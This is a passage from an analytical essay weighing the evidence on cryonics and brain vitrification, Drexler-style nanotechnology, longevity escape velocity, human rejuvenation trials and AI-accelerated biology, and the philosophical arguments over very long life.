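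A different line of research tries to keep the tissue alive. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) studied the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. They soaked slices of mouse brain 0.35 millimetres thick in rising concentrations of antifreeze, cooled them to −196 °C and stored them for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. Their synapses could still strengthen after repeated stimulation, which neuroscientists consider a key mechanism of learning. In one pathway the response grew to 158 per cent of its starting level in untreated slices and 138 per cent in vitrified ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the team compared only eight slices with seven, which may be too few to detect a real difference.

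The team then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull, rewarmed them up to eight days later and cut slices to test. Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue. In that tissue, synapses could again strengthen normally. This is the best evidence so far that vitrification need not destroy a mammal's brain tissue, and it goes well beyond anything available when Becker wrote. German and colleagues tested whether the tissue could still change in the way learning requires, but they did not test whether it retained anything the mice had learned.

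The evidence on whether memories survive vitrification comes from worms. *C. elegans* trained before vitrification kept its learned behaviour after revival, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), one of whose authors ran the experiment. No independent group has repeated it, and the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with a human's 86 billion.

A human brain is about 3,000 times heavier than a mouse's, so its centre cools and warms much more slowly, which gives ice more time to form. German and colleagues say their methods are already near the limit of the tissue size they can handle. They also see limited implications for cryonics, because their mice had not suffered the damage that comes with dying.

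### Brains preserved after death

The main factual dispute between Merkle and Hendricks is how quickly that damage becomes serious. Merkle thinks delays of up to about 16 hours carry a fairly small risk. He cites research in which rat brain tissue left at room temperature for that long kept 83 per cent of its RNA, and says microscopists can still identify synapses days after the heart stops. Song, who wants preservation to work and sells it through her company Nectome, found the limit is about twelve minutes.

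They measure different things. Molecules and synapses can stay in place for hours, but after a few minutes without blood flow the vessels no longer carry chemicals evenly through the brain, so parts of it get no protection and continue to decay. An identifiable synapse is also not much use if nobody can tell which neurons it joined.

Song's best human case was a 46-year-old man with motor neurone disease who chose an assisted death and donated his body to research. She began preserving his brain about 90 minutes after he died, much sooner than most emergency cryonics teams manage. The chemicals never reached some regions. Hayworth looked at images from a region they did reach and did not think its connections could be traced. Song reports the same failure in every other human brain she preserved after an appreciable delay. Nectome has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals' slower procedures,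 but these results were Song's own.

Tests of conventional cryonics chemicals have had more mixed results. In a 2026 preprint, the cryobiologist Greg Fahy and colleagues examined M22, the antifreeze solution that Alcor uses. According to the abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, rabbit brains showed no visible ice damage but shrank enough to obscure their anatomy. Small samples from one human brain contained mostly intact cells and synapses, and partly diluting the M22 restored the normal shape of some neurons. The donor was a realistic case. The review *Honey, I shrunk the brain* notes that he was a 73-year-old cancer patient whose brain had been short of oxygen for two days before death and was not preserved until three hours after it. The reviewer also found the shrunken tissue too compressed to trace easily.

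Fahy called the stored brain "astonishingly well preserved", and the cryopreservation researcher John Bischof replied that "this brain is not alive", in quotations gathered by the Cryonics Society. Bischof is right, but Merkle's argument does not require a living brain. "Pink mush" is therefore too strong for the best cases. Hendricks's point about speed is stronger, since nobody has yet shown a traceable human brain from an ordinary cryonics case. Many patients were preserved less well than Fahy's donor because they died alone or were preserved before modern solutions were available.

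Nectome proposes to schedule the death. The patient would take a blood thinner and then legally prescribed life-ending medication, and surgeons would start as soon as a doctor declared death. Song's team finished the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes and obtained images that appear traceable. In a separate test, they waited five minutes after a rat's heart stopped before starting. They later kept half of its brain at 60 °C for twelve hours, and an outside evaluator, after consulting neuroscientists, judged both halves traceable. If the procedure works as well on people, it largely answers Hendricks's objection about timing, but it excludes anyone who dies suddenly or does not qualify for an assisted death.

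### Machines to do the repair

Reviving a vitrified patient would require removing toxic chemicals, mending cracks, replacing dead cells and curing whatever killed the person, as well as warming the body. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at MIT, proposed machines that could do this. Engineers would first build devices from proteins like those in living cells, then use them to make a second generation of machines from tougher materials such as diamond. These machines could position individual atoms and build copies of themselves. Drexler believed that this technology, called molecular nanotechnology, would make cryonics work, and he signed up to be preserved himself. Kurzweil expects the same machines to reverse ageing.

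The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, said that Drexler's book had started him in nanotechnology. But he thought its central idea was impossible, and the two men debated it in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler argued that computers, conveyors and positioning devices could control reactions by placing the right atoms next to each other. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He also wrote that biology can build a vast range of things but cannot make steel or a silicon crystal, so machines based on biology could not make them either.

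In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker agrees with Smalley that Drexler never explained how to build such a system. The science writer Steven Edwards found many drawings of molecular gears and bearings in Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems*, but no blueprint for the machine that would make things. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2016 for work on molecular machines, told Becker that scaling a car or a bicycle down to molecules "just makes no sense". At that size, heat constantly jostles everything and quantum effects matter, so familiar engineering parts do not behave as they do in a factory. Stoddart expected doctors to use artificial molecular machines eventually, but not the kind Drexler described.

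Kurzweil thinks Drexler won the debate. He says Smalley was arguing that something is impossible because it does not exist today. Merkle writes that "no fundamental issues of physics" prevent recovering the information in a well-preserved brain or putting its atoms back in order. They have a point, because every living cell contains molecular machines that build and repair tissue. But the laws of physics permit many things that nobody knows how to make. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, no one has built Drexler's machine, although Kurzweil had expected devices in the 2020s that could make almost any physical product.

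Cryonics would need less capable machines than Drexler promised. Smalley's remark about materials hardly applies to repairing a brain, which contains no steel. The harder problem is temperature. Protein machines need liquid water and cannot work inside a solid glass at −196 °C, but if the tissue warms up first, it starts to decay again. Repair would require either machines that work in extreme cold, which would depend on Drexler's unproven designs, or tissue that stays stable when warm. Song's rat brain suggests that aldehydes can provide that stability, but they also form bonds throughout the brain that the machines would then have to undo.

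### The odds and the bet

Merkle puts the chance that cryonics will work at 85 per cent or higher, assuming good preservation, the successful development of molecular nanotechnology and a future that is not dystopian. The largest remaining risk he counts, at roughly 10 per cent, is that dementia will have destroyed memories before death. He admits that the assumption of reasonable conditions for preservation is "perhaps the most open to question", but he does not include that doubt in his estimate.

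Suppose, for illustration, that the three assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of being true. The total would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.85, or about 11 per cent. Merkle warns that people who multiply such factors often treat related ones as independent, which makes the total too low. If all three assumptions always held or failed together, the total would be about 43 per cent. But the quality of a preservation today has little to do with the future of nanotechnology, and for someone who dies without a team nearby, an even chance of a good preservation seems too high. If that chance were one in ten and the other assumptions stayed at even odds, the total would fall to about 2 per cent, though none of the inputs to these calculations is a measurement.

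Merkle and Song also disagree about what to believe when evidence is missing. Merkle says there is no evidence that current procedures destroy the information in a brain. Song assumes that a brain is untraceable until someone demonstrates otherwise, because there are far more ways to ruin a brain than to preserve it. Her rule is the better one for a company that charges for the service.

Supporters can accept low odds and still recommend signing up. Merkle imagines an experiment in which one group chooses cryonics and a control group does not. The first group lives if cryonics works, and everyone dies if it fails, so those who signed up lose only their money. This argument is sound for someone who can easily afford cryonics and would welcome waking in an unknown future, but it does not show that the price is reasonable. At $80,000 for a brain, each expected revival costs about $750,000 if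 the chance of success is 11 per cent, and nearly $4 million if it is 2 per cent. Cryonics can also have worse outcomes than death, such as revival with severe damage or into a cruel society. Nectome's customers would also have to choose a date to die and might give up weeks or months of life.

Some supporters now argue that advanced AI has improved the odds of revival. If AI systems soon do research far better than people can, they might develop repair technology by the middle of this century, and a cryonics company would have to stay in business for decades instead of centuries. This is a reasonable argument about two of the risks, slow technology and failing institutions. But some of the same people fear that AI could kill everyone, which would also end stored patients' chance of revival. AI also cannot recover information that no longer exists, so it could not help a patient whose brain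 had decayed too far before the cryonics team arrived.

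## Outrunning ageing, and whether endless life is worth wanting

Kurzweil hopes to avoid needing cryonics by staying alive until medicine can undo the damage of age as fast as it builds up, a threshold known as longevity escape velocity. The biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey set out the argument in a 2004 article in *PLoS Biology*. He treats ageing as the accumulation of several kinds of damage in cells and tissues, and argues that doctors need not repair all of it at once. If an imperfect treatment made sixty-year-olds biologically thirty again, the damage it missed would keep building up and threaten their health again by about ninety. By then, researchers would have had thirty years to improve the treatment.

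### What escape velocity requires

A person is at escape velocity if their remaining life expectancy a year from now will be at least what it is today. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, an American man of 65 could expect 18.12 more years in 2023, and a man of 66 could expect 17.41. For the 65-year-old to be at escape velocity, medicine would have to raise men's remaining life expectancy at 66 by 0.71 years, to 18.12, within a year. (The gap between the two ages is less than a full year because the average at 65 includes men who die before they reach 66.) For women, the figures are 20.66 and 19.87, so the required rise is 0.79 years.

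Past gains have been much slower. In 1940 a man of 65 could expect to live 11.9 more years and a woman 13.4, according to the Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2024). Since then, life expectancy at 65 has risen by about 0.075 years per year for men and 0.087 for women, roughly a tenth of the rate they would need.

A single good year can be misleading. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) report in *United States Life Tables, 2024* that American life expectancy at birth rose from 78.4 years in 2023 to 79.0 in 2024. One-year-olds in 2024 could expect 78.4 more years, the same as newborns in 2023, so American babies technically met the condition. But 45 per cent of the improvement came from fewer deaths from unintentional injury, a category that includes most drug overdoses, and another 11 per cent from fewer COVID-19 deaths. Preventing these deaths doesn't slow ageing,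 and the gains stop once there are none left to prevent.

The life table also suggests why treating diseases one at a time will not be enough. From 65 to the mid-nineties, a man's annual risk of dying doubles every seven to ten years. If doctors halved that risk from 65 onwards, a man of 65 would gain only about five and a half years, roughly what men that age have gained since 1940. To keep him at escape velocity, doctors would have to halve the risk again roughly every eight years, which amounts to cancelling the effect of ageing.

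Kurzweil expects diligent people to reach escape velocity by 2029. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker quotes him telling an audience in 2024 that after 2029 they would get back more than a year for each year that passed, and so "go backwards in time". When asked whether anyone in the room would live for five hundred years, Kurzweil replied "Absolutely". His forecast that he could be biologically forty again by 2024 has failed.

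Even a complete cure for ageing would not get most men to the age of 500. An American man of 30 has about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying within the year. If his risk stayed at that level, he would have an even chance of living another 330 years or so, and about a one in three chance of living another 500. Kurzweil answers that by 2045 computers will be able to capture everything in a person's brain, and so re-create someone killed in an explosion. His promises of the longest lives therefore depend on mind uploading as well as medicine.

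### Whether there is a biological limit

In the interview *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, Becker told Duran that there are "hard biological limits" on the body and that people are probably already reaching them. Later he was more cautious, saying that medicine might extend lives quite a bit further, that some evidence suggests otherwise, and that nobody knows for sure.

The best evidence for a limit comes from S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, who published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* in *Nature Aging* in 2024. They studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed overall since 1990, and concluded that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100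 in any of these populations.

Other demographers distrust predictions of a ceiling on life expectancy. In *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002), Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years, passing one proposed maximum after another. Olshansky's newer data give reason to doubt that this pace will continue. But even three months a year is less than half of what a newborn would need for escape velocity, so neither side's figures show that it has been reached.

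They also cannot show that escape is impossible, because they describe populations in which nobody had a treatment for ageing itself. Olshansky's team write that radical extension is implausible unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing. Becker's own example of speed records illustrates the same limitation of past data, because centuries of records for horses would not have predicted the steam train. Whether escape is possible depends on whether treatments for ageing work in people.

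### Rejuvenation treatments in people

The most ambitious candidate is partial cellular reprogramming. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can return an adult cell to a state like that of an embryonic stem cell. Partial reprogramming switches on some of these genes for a limited time, so that a nerve cell, for example, loses some chemical marks of age but remains a nerve cell. If the genes stay on too long, the cell may lose its identity and form a tumour.

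The results in mice are striking, though easy to exaggerate. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the genes to restore some vision in old mice and in mice with a form of glaucoma. The company Rejuvenate Bio later gave the same three genes to mice that were 124 weeks old, which is very old for a mouse. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The treatment doubled their remaining lifespan but increased their total lifespan by only about 7 per cent.

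Human trials have barely started. In January 2026 Life Biosciences, a company Sinclair co-founded, announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its trial of the three genes in people with glaucoma and another disease of the optic nerve. Doctors inject the genes into one eye, and the genes are active only while the patient takes an antibiotic. The trial mainly tests whether the treatment is safe. If the treatment also improves vision, that would be important evidence that reprogramming works in human tissue, but the eye is small and unusually easy to reach.

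Other treatments that worked in mice have disappointed. Unity Biotechnology developed a drug to clear senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and can inflame the tissue around them. In 2020 the company reported that the drug had done no better than a placebo against knee arthritis. No trial has yet shown that any treatment makes people live longer by slowing ageing.

### The case that AI will speed this up

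Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most influential reply to this slow record in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a title he and Becker both took from a poem by Richard Brautigan. Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150, and that people could then reach escape velocity, though he added that there was no guarantee biology would allow it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade.

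Amodei noted that life expectancy had nearly doubled during the twentieth century, so doubling it again would match the trend. But much of that gain came from saving children, as he acknowledged, and life expectancy for men at 65 rose by only about six years between 1940 and 2023. His better argument is that a huge supply of skilled artificial researchers would find treatments that would have taken people decades to find. AI's recent record in mathematics and computing makes this much easier to believe than it was when Becker finished his book.

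AI can speed up the search for treatments, but testing them is still slow. In about eighteen months, Insilico Medicine used AI to find a biological target and a candidate drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company didn't publish results from a twelve-week trial of 71 patients until 2025, and larger trials were still needed.

A trial of a treatment for ageing could show a benefit within five years if the effect were large. Suppose a drug halved the risk of death in men of 65, and a thousand men took it while another thousand took a placebo. On the Social Security figures, about 91 of the placebo group would die within five years, against about 46 of the treated men, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance. If the drug cut the risk by only a tenth, a five-year trial would need about 16,000 men in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

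Amodei suggested that with a reliable biological marker of ageing, researchers could see within months whether a treatment was working. Researchers already have "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. But a drug could change the marks without changing how long anyone lives, and researchers would have to follow treated people for years to rule that out. Kurzweil expects computers to simulate trials in hours, but researchers would have to check the simulations against real patients before anyone could safely rely on them.

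This comes close to ruling out Kurzweil's date, because a five-year trial that began today would end in late 2031. Doctors could offer a drug before a trial had shown that it extends life, and some people would take it, but they would not know whether they had outrun ageing. Amodei's longer and vaguer timetable is still possible.

### Entropy

Becker also argues from physics. He told Duran that because entropy always increases, any living thing will accumulate disorder in its cells until it dies, and the universe will eventually die too. The Extropians themselves called entropy "the supreme enemy of human hope".

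The first half of this argument does not work. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy cannot fall in an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. A living body is not isolated, because it takes in food and oxygen and gives off heat and waste. It can therefore restore order inside itself while the total disorder of the body and its surroundings rises. Becker knows this, and told Hendrix that a supply of low-entropy energy is "literally how the biological processes of life work".

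The hydra, a small freshwater animal that constantly replaces its cells, shows no rise in death rate with age in laboratory studies lasting years. Every person alive descends from an unbroken line of cells more than three billion years old. That line survived partly because natural selection removed its damaged members, but a body cannot discard damaged parts of its brain in the same way. Keeping one person in repair may therefore be very hard, but thermodynamics does not limit human life to 120 years, or even to a thousand.

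The second half is sound, because on current physics the universe will run out of usable energy, trillions upon trillions of years from now, and no pattern that depends on energy can outlast it. That rules out endless life. But in *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil promised that people would "live as long as we want", and the second law of thermodynamics doesn't prevent someone from living the thousand years they want. Becker's objection does apply to Kurzweil's further hope, which he presents as the goal of the Singularity, that a future civilisation will overcome gravity and other cosmological forces.

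### Fear of death

Becker thinks that fear of death drives most of these hopes. He calls the fear completely natural and says he shares it. He thinks it is stronger than normal in technology billionaires, because death is the final loss of control and they are as subject to it as everyone else. He says Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, for example, has been explicit about finding death unacceptable.

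Becker may be right about the motive, and Kurzweil has said that his father's death shaped his interest in the subject. But a motive does not refute a claim, and Becker does not usually argue as if it did. Fear of smallpox presumably led many people to support vaccination, and the vaccine worked. The motive is still a good reason to check the evidence more carefully, since people too easily believe what they want to be true.

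Transhumanists also argue that people's acceptance of death needs explaining. Nick Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005) describes a kingdom that sends thousands of people a day to feed a dragon. Since nobody can kill it, the kingdom's thinkers come up with reasons why being eaten is natural and gives life meaning. When engineers finally build a missile that can kill it, the king realises they could have done so years earlier if people had not grown used to the deaths. Max More's *A Letter to Mother Nature* (1999) similarly calls ageing and death a tyranny that people should no longer tolerate.

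The fable is a good argument against the claim that death is good because it is natural. However, it assumes that the missile can be built, which Becker disputes. For people who will in fact die, accepting death may be sensible rather than a rationalisation.

### Whether a very long life would be good

Becker says little about whether long life would be worth having, beyond remarking that removing the limit might not be pleasant. The philosopher Bernard Williams took up the question in a 1973 essay, *The Makropulos Case*, which discusses a fictional woman who has been 42 for three hundred years and has become cold and bored. He argued that anyone who lived for ever would eventually exhaust the desires that made them who they were. If they then acquired entirely new desires, it is unclear why the original person should look forward to that future. John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that many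 pleasures, such as music, food and friendship, can be enjoyed repeatedly if they are suitably spaced.

Williams's argument is strongest against a life that nobody can leave. Kurzweil offers life for as long as people want it, so a person who grew tired after six hundred years could stop. In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test that also applies here. Anyone who thinks longer lives would be worse should say whether shorter ones would be better and, if not, why the present length is about right. One good answer may be that societies need new generations to replace entrenched leaders. This is a serious worry about billionaires who live for centuries, but it concerns how a society shares wealth and power as well as how long its members live.

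Becker does describe endless life as an upload. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines people living in a simulated copy of nature that lacks nature's originality, like a virtual reality they can never leave. He calls the aim a "padded playground". This is a fair criticism of some descriptions of life after the Singularity, but it doesn't apply to someone who lives to 300 in the physical world.

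Becker's harshest moral criticism is of what Kurzweil imagines for the rest of the universe. Swarms of self-copying nanobots would spread from star to star and turn matter into computers, using molecular nanotechnology that nobody has built. Kurzweil estimates that the result could perform about 10^90 calculations a second, and describes it as the universe waking up. Becker calls it total destruction, "colonialism on a universal scale", and asks who would have the right to decide on it. Kurzweil replies that using 0.01 per cent of the universe's matter and energy would still provide 10^86 calculations a second and leave the rest alone. Becker doubts this restraint because Kurzweil writes so often about saturating the universe with intelligence.

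Becker has reason to doubt it, but long life does not require such a project. Even at 10^26 operations a second for each brain, the figure Becker prefers, simulating all eight billion people alive today would take about 10^36 operations a second. Kurzweil's restrained version would supply about 10^50 times as much. The extra capacity is for growth. Becker pointed out to Hendrix that if energy use kept growing by 3 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in little more than a thousand years, but a civilisation of very old people could choose not to grow.

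### Ćirković's reply

*The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), by an astronomer in Belgrade, is the most direct transhumanist answer to the book. The *Journal of Posthuman Studies* accepted it in March 2026. Much of it is invective, but it makes two relevant arguments. One is that Becker contradicts himself by calling these futures both impossible and dangerous. Vampires would be dangerous if they existed, Ćirković writes, but nobody needs to worry about them.

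The answer in Becker's text is that people can do harm in pursuit of something impossible. Becker told Duran that he would not mind if technology leaders believed until the end that AI would save them from death, if it comforted them. He objects because they make business decisions and influence policy based on such beliefs. His example to Hendrix was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who by Becker's account argued that since the world will miss its climate goals anyway, it should use even more energy to reach advanced AI sooner. Becker also condemns the computerised universe itself, but his claim is that it would be monstrous if anyone could create it, which is consistent with thinking that nobody can.

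Ćirković also argues that Becker judges future technology by today's plans. He cites Becker's claim that everyone in a Mars base like the one Elon Musk wants to build would die without supplies from Earth. Ćirković compares this to a Sumerian engineer who knows only stone wheels and concludes that lands without the right stone can never have carts. Early settlers would depend on Earth, he says, but later ones almost certainly would not.

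He does not discuss uploading, cryonics or ageing in any detail, but his argument partly applies to them. It counts against Becker's talk of hard biological limits, because nobody knows what medicine will be able to do in 2150. It helps Kurzweil much less, because Kurzweil has promised results to people who are already old. A treatment that could save them by 2029 would have to be in human trials now, but the current trials are testing whether three genes are safe in one eye.
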